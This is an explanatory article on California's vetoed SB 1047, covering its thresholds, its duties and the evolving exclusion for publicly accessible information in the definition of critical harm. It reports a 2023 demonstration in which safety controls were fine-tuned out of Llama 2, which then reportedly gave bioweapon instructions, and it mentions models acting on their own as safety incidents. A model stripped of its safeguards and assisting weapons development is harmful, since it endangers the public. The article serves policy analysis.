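# The exclusion for publicly accessible information in SB 1047's definition of critical harm

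## SB 1047 and its definition of critical harm

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models guard against a short list of disasters, including mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons. The bill called such a disaster a "critical harm". Its definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without such a model, in response to the common objection that chatbots only repeat what is already public. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. No court or agency ever applied the exclusion, so any account of what it would have done has to rest on the text.

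### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. In Sacramento a "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that promotes a bill. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, described as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, quoted him calling the bill "light touch" and saying that it put into law commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily.

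Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, according to the vote record of CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill. Two Assembly committees heard it, on June 18 and July 2, according to *SB 1047* in the legislative tracker of the news organisation CalMatters. Wiener amended the bill more than once during this process, and the early versions used the term "hazardous capability" instead of "critical harm", with a different test.

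The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The press release from Wiener's office that day gave the vote as 49 to 15. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had amended the bill, and it agreed to the changes on August 29 by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In a message quoted in IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes*, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. The legislature did not override the veto.

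### Covered models and their derivatives

The duties in the bill fell on anyone who trained a "covered model". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could qualify in two ways:

- Its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million.
- Its maker produced it by fine-tuning a covered model (that is, by adjusting the trained model with additional data), used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to do so, and spent more than $10 million on them.

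In both cases the developer had to meet the computing and cost thresholds together. The cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of the work, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company that owned its chips would still have priced the run as if it had rented them.

The computing and dollar thresholds for a new model coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing is cheaper than that, the dollar threshold determines whether the bill covers a model. At 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, for instance, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, and a developer would have to use twice as many operations before any duty applied. From January 1, 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, was to set the computing thresholds by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.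 The agency could not lower the dollar thresholds, which changed only with inflation.

A developer also had to consider "covered model derivatives", meaning what other people might make from its model. The definition covered unmodified copies, copies altered without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with computing power at or below the 3 × 10^25 threshold. Oddly, the last category carries the same condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is not a derivative unless it was also combined with other software. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this, since cheap fine-tuning is the obvious way to strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

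### What a developer would have had to do

Nearly all of the main duties were defined in terms of critical harm. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to set out a procedure for testing the model and its derivatives for that risk, and the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

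A second set of duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions and any resulting critical harm could be traced back to the model.

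After completing these steps, a developer still could not release a covered model or a derivative, or use it for anything beyond those three purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition depended on risk, not just on the capability considered in the assessment, so a developer could lawfully release a model capable of helping someone build a weapon if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

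"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law: the care that a sensible person would take in the circumstances. California already holds people to it in general, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill, citing the section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through want of ordinary care. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that under this standard a developer did not have to prove anything in advance or prevent every harm. The bill listed four considerations that would bear on whether a developer had met the standard, none of them conclusive:

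- how good its protocol was;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

Once the model was in use, the developer had to review its procedures every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor annually. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly statement of compliance that assessed the nature and size of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which the bill defined as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such incidents could include theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested.

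### Enforcement and penalties

The Attorney General could sue for any violation. The court could impose a civil penalty if a violation in 2026 or later caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the caps were about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs, which were not subject to these caps.

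The penalty could apply to a single injury caused by a violation of the bill, even if no critical harm had occurred. But the violation usually had to relate to critical harm, as when a developer failed to test for it or released a model despite an unreasonable risk of it. The definition therefore mattered before any disaster, because it determined which harms developers had to look for.

The bill also barred developers from punishing employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered. This protection is hard to reconcile with the definition of critical harm, which includes only harms that covered models and their derivatives cause or materially enable. Under a strict reading, a small model that was not a derivative of a covered model could never pose a risk of "critical harm",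 so the protection for employees who reported on one would have no effect. A court would probably have looked for a broader reading, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally.

### The four kinds of critical harm

The definition covers four kinds of harm, each of which a covered model or a derivative must have "caused or materially enabled":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
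- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or for which it gives precise instructions;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

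The weapons category requires mass casualties and has no alternative threshold for financial damage. A radiological attack that made a port unusable for a year but killed nobody would not meet it, though it might well fall under the fourth category. For the third category, the crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the solicitation or abetting of such a crime. The bill defines neither "mass casualties" nor "materially enabled", and most cases of human misuse would have depended on the meaning of the second phrase.

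The definition of critical harm has three exclusions. The first, section 22602(g)(2)(A), is the public-information exclusion. It removes harms that a model's output causes or materially enables if the information in that output is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model or a derivative of one. Another exclusion removes harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to do the damage. The third removes harms that did not come from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

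Suppose a covered model explains how a toxin damages the body, any good university textbook explains it equally well, and someone who read the model's answer later uses the toxin to kill many people. If the textbook counts as reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, harm from the model's explanation is not a critical harm. The developer would not have had to test for that harm or build safeguards against it, and the risk of it could not have made the release unlawful. But the bill left other laws in force, so a victim's family could still have tried an ordinary negligence suit.

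The exclusion is most relevant to weapons and to the "precise instructions" part of the cyberattack category, where the harm depends on what a person learns from the model. It is much less relevant to the third category. When a model breaks into a system by itself, the damage comes from what the model does, and it matters little whether the technique is publicly documented.

### Baseline, uplift, marginal risk and tacit knowledge

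People arguing about the exclusion use four terms from research on AI misuse, none of which appeared in the bill. Lock-picking will illustrate all four.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 beginners can open a front-door lock after an afternoon with library books and online videos. This is the baseline, or what people can do without an AI model. Suppose that 25 out of another 100 beginners can open the lock with the same books and videos plus a chatbot. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than at the baseline, which here is 15 in 100.

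Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk that exists without it. In the example, it is the number of extra burglaries in town because of the chatbot. A large uplift may add little marginal risk, since a better lesson in lock-picking changes little if most burglars would rather break a window. Marginal risk can also be large when the uplift is small, if the few people it helps can do enormous damage.

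Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and written sources convey poorly. For example, a lock-picker has to recognise the slight give of a pin as it sets. Books describe the sensation, but most beginners need an hour or two of practice with a lock before they can tell a set pin from a stuck one.

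## The objection that chatbots only repeat public information

Many critics of AI weapons rules saw a chatbot as something like the lock-picker's library book. The burglar could already read the book, so a chatbot that repeats it teaches him nothing. Applied to weapons, the objection has four steps:

1. Language models learn from public text.
2. Whatever a model can tell someone about weapons is therefore already available.
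3. The model therefore adds no risk.
4. A law aimed at that risk is therefore misdirected.

People who made this objection in 2023 and early 2024 often conflated three claims. The availability argument is that the information is already public. The skills argument is that attackers are stopped by a lack of the laboratory skill, equipment and materials needed to make a weapon, not by a lack of information. The library argument is that the law should not punish a developer when its model tells people what a librarian or teacher may lawfully tell them.

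These claims are independent. If the skills argument is right, it hardly matters whether the instructions are public, since secret instructions would not help an amateur either. The library argument is about fairness, so someone could accept it and still believe that chatbots make attacks more likely.

### Harris and Zuckerberg at the Senate forum

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known statement of the objection that chatbots only repeat public information at a meeting of senators, technology executives and advocates on September 13, 2023. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the meeting that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released for download. He said the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that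 anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people cited by the Press Herald.

Zuckerberg's prepared text for the day, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), included the line that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", so he was not arguing against all regulation. But if his retort was correct, Harris's demonstration was unimportant, because nobody needs to strip the safeguards from a model to get information that a search engine already gives them.

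Outsiders could not easily check either claim. People at the meeting described the model's answer only as a detailed walkthrough for making an anthrax weapon. That description does not show whether the steps were correct or whether a beginner could have found them in the same form online.

### From public text to public answers

Six days later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, clearly stated the first step to the Senate Intelligence Committee when he said that language models are "trained on public data, publicly available data, not on private user data" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He was answering Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked who would be responsible if the intelligence agencies spied on an American unlawfully. LeCun's point was that the models did not invade anyone's privacy, and he was not talking about weapons.

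The objection was roughly right about the chatbots of the time. A model might even provide less information than was publicly available. LeCun told the senators, for example, that Meta had removed the most toxic material from Llama 2's training data.

The problem with the second step is that a chatbot may combine public information into something no one has published. In the same testimony, LeCun explained that models learn to represent the meaning, style and syntax of text, which lets them answer questions, write essays and write code. A program that a model writes to a customer's specification may be new even if every technique in it comes from a textbook. Similarly, five facts might each appear in a different journal article, written for a different purpose, without anyone having published the plan that combines them.

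A model can also do things with public information that a page of search results does not. It can gather scattered facts and put them in order. It can explain a technical term to a beginner, and explain it more simply if the beginner is still lost. It can often work out a person's likely mistake from their description of the problem. A novice lock-picker whose pick keeps slipping, for example, may own a book that explains why but not know which page to read. Teachers help people in the same ways, and they are useful even though the material they teach is in the library.

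A particular model may not do this well. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, pointed out at the hearing that even the most advanced language models were prone to "hallucinate", or make things up. A beginner often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an unreliable chatbot could set back an attacker's project more than an accurate textbook would. In 2023 this was a fair reason to doubt that chatbots helped much, but it depended on a defect that developers were working hard to remove.

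Some AI systems do not fit the first step. Biological design tools are models that learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and can propose molecules that no text describes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quoted Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who expects that people will soon put biological questions to AI agents that run such tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Such a system's output would not be a repetition of public text.

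### Marginal risk and the case for open models

Researchers who wanted to defend open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, developed the availability argument most carefully. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) proposed judging such models by their marginal risk. (Foundation models include the large language models behind chatbots.) Most of the paper's 25 authors came from universities, but some worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, companies with a stake in open software.

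Marginal risk is always measured against a baseline. An earlier policy brief by several of the same researchers had offered two, "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", as quoted in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a conference at Columbia University. The comparison with closed models measures the risk a developer adds by releasing the weights instead of selling access. The comparison with older technologies, such as web search, measures the risk that AI itself adds. SB 1047 covered open and closed models alike, so the second comparison mattered more to the bill as a whole.

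Kapoor and colleagues used biology to explain why the baseline matters. Open models can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, they wrote, yet "such information is publicly available on the Internet". An open model that offers biological facts found on Wikipedia would, in their terms, only duplicate an existing risk. They asked anyone who claims a risk of misuse to do six things:

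- specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the existing defences;
- give evidence of the marginal risk;
- consider how easily society could defend against it;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, clearly specified the threat that people without training might obtain and create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. It covered existing defences in part. Kapoor and colleagues found nothing adequate on the other four points, and noted that the paper made "no comparison to similar risks based on widely available information on the Internet". Gopal and colleagues later accepted, in reply to critics, that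 without a comparison group using Google their paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but they stood by their warning about future models.

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn had made a similar complaint in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after checking every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against releasing powerful open models. The blogger traced the evidence to one experiment with no control group, apart from statements by the AI company Anthropic, which rested on data outsiders could not see. A number of AI researchers shared the post, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023).

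These criticisms were strong, but they established only that nobody had measured the added risk, which is a weaker claim than the objection's third step, that there is none. Kapoor and colleagues made the weaker claim, writing that "current research is insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" and that an incomplete study was not necessarily a flawed one. They added in a footnote that two early experiments had found no significant advantage over internet access. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* made the same distinction, agreeing that current models did not seem very helpful for bioterrorism but arguing that the post understated the case for risk.

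Kapoor and colleagues also considered fake sexual images of real people, which people were making with Photoshop long before AI could generate images. They nonetheless concluded that open image models posed considerable marginal risk, partly because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. If ease of use counts for fake images, it ought to count for weapons too, and the presence of instructions on the internet does not settle the question by itself. The two cases differ in one important way, however, because a fake image is finished once the file exists, while someone with good instructions for a weapon still has all the physical work to do.

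LeCun gave a different reason for thinking the marginal risk was low. He told the Intelligence Committee that open language models had been available for about three years and that the harm had not occurred. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he thought critics overstated the risks of open models, and he saw a greater danger in regulation that left a few companies in control of AI. But three years without such harm are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and even weaker evidence about future models with abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

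Supporters of SB 1047 were concerned about future models. In a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed for its hearing on April 2, 2024, Wiener conceded that "current models do not yet possess hazardous capabilities", but said that they showed warning signs and that the bill's computing threshold was above anything developers had then trained. The Center for AI Safety, writing in support, cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for the view that it was no longer obvious that new models would lack catastrophic capabilities. A finding that Llama 2 was no better than Google therefore could not refute the case for the bill. Supporters could not point to measured harm from models that did not yet exist, but they could reasonably ask for testing.

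### Skill and materials

The skills argument was more common among people with practical knowledge of weapons. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Semafor in November 2023 that an AI tool fine-tuned for biology might pose a higher risk than a general chatbot, but that the physical engineering would remain very difficult. Kapoor and colleagues raised the same possibility in their footnote, writing that "access to information might not be a major barrier" and that stronger measures might lie downstream. They criticised Gopal and colleagues for leaving out controls on the purchase of raw materials and on DNA synthesisers, machines that would matter even to a well-informed attacker.

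This argument is stronger than the claim that everything is on the internet, because it identifies things a text-based model cannot supply, such as a pathogen or a fermenter. It is weaker about skill. A tutor who hears what went wrong can pass on some tacit knowledge, and a model that does this in a laboratory would supply some of the skill its user lacks.

The real risk also depends on "who these tools will help the most", as Transformer put it in 2026. An amateur lacks nearly everything needed to make a weapon, so better information may not bring him much closer to one. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory might need help with only one or two steps.

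*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay written after the dispute over SB 1047, estimates the risk from open models that significantly help amateurs. It guesses that releasing them would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and puts the expected toll at around 100,000 deaths a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so the larger figure requires either about three times that increase or some worse pandemics. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. The estimate also assumes that the models help amateurs, which defenders of the skills argument deny.

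### What a library may lend

This objection became prominent in the spring of 2024, as the bill moved through the Senate. Two prominent venture capitalists spread the claim that the bill could make open-source developers liable when a model gave out dangerous information that anyone could find through Google. This misread the bill. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April applied only to harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A harm that an attacker could have caused as easily with Google would not have met that test. But the definition didn't mention public information, so developers had to infer this from the general phrase.

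Another critic, Nick Moran, compared the bill's treatment of modified models to a ban on selling blank books. He suggested that a developer might train a model with no knowledge of chemical weapons, and a stranger might then fine-tune it on weapons manuals. The comparison works if the fine-tuned model is no more useful than the manuals, but not if the model can explain them and answer questions about them, because a blank book doesn't help readers understand what someone else writes in it.

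Jeremy Howard, the chief executive of the AI research lab Answer.AI, argued more broadly about general-purpose tools in a submission to the bill's drafters dated April 29, 2024. Howard's *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) reflects in its title his view that the bill would defeat its own purpose. He wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use models, not how companies develop them. On that view, the developer is like a library or a publisher, and the law should target the person who does the harm.

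The comparison is fair for plain facts, since it would be strange to hold an AI company responsible for a paragraph that a schoolteacher may read aloud. It is less convincing for a long exchange in which a model helps one person through a particular project, since few people would excuse a teacher who knowingly did that for a student planning a massacre. A model may not detect what its user intends, and the developer of an open model normally cannot see the conversation. Howard and the bill's supporters mainly disagree about whether that should excuse the developer or make it more careful before release, and evidence about what is on the internet will not resolve this disagreement.

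### Which argument an exclusion could meet

None of the opposition letters quoted in the committee's April analysis made the public-information objection. A coalition led by the state chamber of commerce complained that the thresholds would soon be obsolete and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote of "imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". The committee answered that industry leaders and prominent academics had warned of such threats. An exclusion for public information would not have satisfied Chamber of Progress, because the group denied that the danger was real.

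The exclusion fits the library argument best, because under it the law would treat a model much as it treats a book. It also partly accepts the availability argument, since it recognizes that some of the weapons information models produce is already available and makes the developer responsible only for the rest. People who believed that all of this information was available should have had little to fear from the bill's weapons provisions, because if they were right, the exclusion would have covered all of it. The hard cases are those in which the facts are all public but the model assembles or explains them.

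An exclusion for public information cannaddress the skills argument, which is about whether the model's help made a real difference to the attack. Someone who believes that laboratory work is the barrier thinks that even a novel, secret recipe would do little harm, but the exclusion would not apply to such a recipe.

Marginal risk also covers more than whether information is public. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, showed this in the spring of 2024 using the FBI's estimate that cybercrime caused about $12.5 billion in losses in 2023. If 5 percent of criminals switched to the best open model, they would account for about $625 million of those losses, above the bill's $500 million threshold, even if the model had not increased their takings. The example fit the bill poorly, because the bill counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and not ordinary fraud. But it showed that a model can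 assist a crime without adding to the damage, even when its help has nothing to do with providing information, as may happen when it drafts a fraudster's emails.

For open models, the version of the exclusion that the legislature passed allowed only one of the two comparisons that the marginal-risk researchers had proposed. Because other covered models did not count as public sources, the developer of an open covered model could not have defended itself by showing that a rival's closed covered model gave the same answers. This limit made sense because without it, two companies with equally dangerous models could each have pointed to the other's model, and neither would have been responsible.

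## How the wording changed between February and August 2024

The rule that another covered model does not count as a public source is older than the exclusion for public information. In the spring of 2024, the bill had a broader test that compared what an attacker could do with a covered model to what the same attacker could do without any covered model. An Assembly committee replaced this test with the exclusion in June, and Wiener reworded the exclusion over the summer.

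Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, and the legislature amended it ten times between March 20 and August 22. At least four of the amended versions (April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16) did not change the relevant wording. The version that went to the governor, dated September 3, has the same wording as the August 22 text.

### The spring test for "hazardous capability"

By March 20 most of the bill depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". The California Senate Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill first, described this as the ability of a covered model to help someone bring about one of four harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The four harms, the first of which involved mass-casualty weapons, were early versions of those in the final text. The bill also used the term "critical harm", but only as a cross-reference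 to this list.

The test already required a developer to compare an attacker who had a covered model with the same attacker who had no covered model but had everything else that existed, such as search engines, libraries, colleagues and AI models too small for the bill to cover. If the harm was about as hard to cause either way, the capability was not hazardous.

The test was how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model, and the availability of information mattered only so far as it affected that difficulty. Suppose a small group would need two years to make a weapon from textbooks, but only three months with a covered model that diagnoses failed experiments. The capability would be hazardous even if every fact in the model's answers were in print, because the work would be much harder without the model. If a model instead revealed an unpublished shortcut that saved the group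 one afternoon, the capability would probably not be hazardous, even though the information was new. Critics who thought that laboratory skill was the real barrier could have argued their case under this test.

The bill did not define "significantly" or specify whose difficulty mattered. A model might make a weapon far easier for a chemistry student to produce but no easier for a professional chemist, and the bill did not specify which of them to use as the standard.

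A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The amendments of April 16, which appear in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional for developers to seek one before training. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. A developer making this judgment before training therefore had to compare an attacker's prospects with and without the model, including versions that other people might later fine-tune.

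### A circular baseline in June

On June 5 Wiener changed the baseline so that a harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", in the words of the California Legislature's text of that date. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the amendment clarified that the definition did not apply to exempt models.

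Read literally, the new wording also put exempt models into the baseline, because an attacker without access to dangerous covered models could still use the safe ones. This made the definition circular, since a model was exempt if it had no hazardous capability, and whether it had one now depended on which models were exempt. Including safe covered models was still sensible in principle, because they might become common and an attacker would then have them anyway.

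Under this wording, a developer could conclude either that a powerful model that would greatly help a bomb-maker was exempt or that it was not. If the developer first assumes the model is exempt, the attacker in the baseline already has it. The harm is then no harder to cause in the baseline, so the model has no hazardous capability and qualifies for the exemption. If the developer first assumes the model is not exempt, the attacker in the baseline lacks it, the harm is much harder to cause, and the model does not qualify. A court would presumably have rejected a reading that let a model qualify for the exemption because the developer had assumed it was exempt.

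FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, lists the June 5 changes as the author's own amendments, so they did not come from a committee vote. The Assembly committee that took up the bill two weeks later quoted the definition without the new words and gave no reason for them. The new words stayed in the bill for fifteen days.

### The first exclusion for public information

The exclusion first appeared in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed for its hearing on June 18. The new text excluded from critical harm any harms "caused or enabled by information that a covered model outputs" if the information was "otherwise publicly accessible". It contained neither "reasonably" nor "ordinary person", and it did not specify which kinds of sources counted. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee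 approved the bill 8 to 0, and the Assembly amended it on June 20.

The committee objected that the old test was too broad. Its example was an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's maker could as easily have used a knife, so the harm might not be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, and the bill might not cover it. The example did not quite fit the bill, because the category for autonomous crimes then required $500 million of damage, which a stabbing spree would be unlikely to cause. (The same set of amendments added mass casualties as an alternative.) But the objection applies to any harm that a model causes by itself and a person could have caused by ordinary means. The old test excluded such harms for a reason unrelated to any information the model provided.

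The committee responded to this objection by writing the test's purpose into the bill, as Wiener and the sponsors had described it. It could instead have kept the test for weapons and cyberattacks and dropped it for autonomous crimes. Wiener and the sponsors had told the committee that they meant to cover information that a model could provide but that people "could easily" find elsewhere, such as online. This is the best evidence that they had the public-information objection in mind before June, even though the spring text never mentioned it.

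The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the June wording as narrower than the spring test. It was narrower for harms that do not depend on information, but for information it was narrower in some cases and broader in others. If a model shortened a group's work from two years to three months, its help counted under the spring test. Under the June wording, that help would not have counted if every fact was in print somewhere, even in a journal that the group would never have found. An unpublished shortcut that saved one afternoon would probably not have counted under the spring test, but it fell outside the June exclusion, so a harm that it "enabled" could count.

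The definition of critical harm also covered harms from covered model derivatives, but the June exclusion mentioned only information that "a covered model" outputs. Read strictly, the exclusion protected the developer if its model repeated a textbook, but not if someone's fine-tuned copy did. The final text mentions derivatives as well.

#### What the committee thought was wrong with it

The committee called its own solution "imperfect" for two reasons. The first concerned Section 230, a federal law that generally stops people from suing websites over what their users post. If a website could host dangerous instructions without liability, and a developer's model could then repeat them because they were on the website, the developer would in effect get the same protection as the website. The committee somewhat overstated the problem, since the exclusion only removed harms from SB 1047 and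 left ordinary negligence law in place. Still, the later amendments did not fix it, because the final exclusion also depends on what other people have made available.

The other problem was that information online might have come from another advanced AI. Suppose a user gets a plan for a weapon from one company's model and posts it on a forum. Under the June wording, the plan is now publicly accessible, so that company and every other developer whose model gives the same plan can rely on the exclusion. The spring test had avoided at least part of this problem because its baseline left out covered models altogether, but the committee's rewrite did not keep that feature.

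According to the analysis, Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording by "workshopping a narrow exemption" for critical harms that relates to models' ability to produce information.

The June amendments also removed the rest of the spring structure. They replaced "hazardous capability" throughout the bill with the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm" and eliminated the limited duty exemption. The state chamber of commerce had complained that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could not know until they had trained it. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing, and added that a bill treating very large models as inherently risky should not fully exempt some of them. From June 20, every developer of a covered model had to assess the model's risks. The exclusion now determined which harms developers had to consider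 in carrying out their duties, and no longer helped determine whether most of those duties applied.

### Sources other than a covered model

The words "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" entered the bill between June 20 and August 22. They address the committee's worry about information from another advanced AI and restore the limit from the spring test. Information no longer counts as public just because a rival's covered model provides it, but it is less clear whether a forum post that copies the model's answer makes it public.

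The Assembly amended the bill three times in that period: on July 3, after its Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1, and on August 19 and 22. The sponsors' fairly detailed published explanation of the August changes does not mention this phrase, which makes July 3 the somewhat more likely date. The explanation also omits the exclusion for a covered model combined with other software, which appeared during the same two months. In the statements cited here, neither the sponsors nor Wiener said who asked for that provision or why.

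### The August 15 amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on August 15 with many amendments, which the Assembly added to the text on August 19. Nathan Calvin explained the amendments for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so he gave his reasons as an advocate for the bill.

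Most of the changes made the bill easier on developers:

- Civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.
- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", the stricter-sounding standard in the earlier text.
- The planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared, and the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks.
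- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties as a developer.
- Developers would have to record specific tests before releasing a model, where previously they had to specify them before training it.

By contrast, the change to the public-information wording narrowed the exclusion and so brought more harms within the bill. The information now had to be "reasonably" accessible "by an ordinary person". Calvin explained that access "only by people with highly specialized skills" would not be enough for the exclusion to apply. He wrote that it would be a critical harm if, for example, experts synthesized obscure virology papers to assemble and release a biological weapon.

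Calvin called this a clarification, but it changed the result in the case he described. An obscure virology paper that anyone can download is "publicly accessible" in the ordinary sense, and the June text set no condition on who could find or understand it. A developer could have used that text to exclude a harm that the August text was meant to include. Calvin gave no separate reason for "reasonably".

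The spring test did not specify whose difficulty mattered. The August wording used an ordinary person as the standard, but only for deciding whether information was available, not for measuring how much the model had helped.

#### Harms that the developer did not enable

Calvin also explained an amendment on causation. He wrote that if a bad actor turned a safe covered model into a dangerous one, the original developer should not be responsible if its model had been no help, because the attacker "could have just as easily made a dangerous model from scratch". He said tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already worked this way, and the amendment made clear that the bill was not intended to override it.

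This is the reason on record for the third exclusion, which removes harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. The exclusion partly addresses the complaint Nick Moran made in the spring, when he compared the bill's treatment of modified models to a ban on blank books. But the protection would have been modest. Few attackers could train a $100 million model from scratch, so a developer would more plausibly have argued that the attacker could have fine-tuned a smaller open model with the same result.

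Calvin again relies on a comparison with what the attacker could have done otherwise. The committee had removed that comparison from the definition in June because it was too broad, but it came back in August as part of causation. The final definition has "materially enabled" where the June text had only "enabled". In the California Legislature's final text, the clause on testing procedures still refers to the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without "materially". This probably made little difference, because the definition of critical harm itself contained the word.

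The main steps were as follows.

| Version | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 to May 16 | Harms "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Compared difficulty with and without covered models, for every kind of harm |
| June 5 | Adds "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" | Put exempt models into the baseline and made the definition circular |
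| June 20 | Excludes harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" | Replaced the test of difficulty with a test of availability, for information only |
| Between June 20 and August 22 | Adds "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | Stopped developers from relying on the answers of other covered models |
| August 19 | Adds "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person" | Brought back harms from information that only specialists could get |
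| August 19 | Excludes harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable | Protected developers whose models made no real difference |

### What Anthropic asked for

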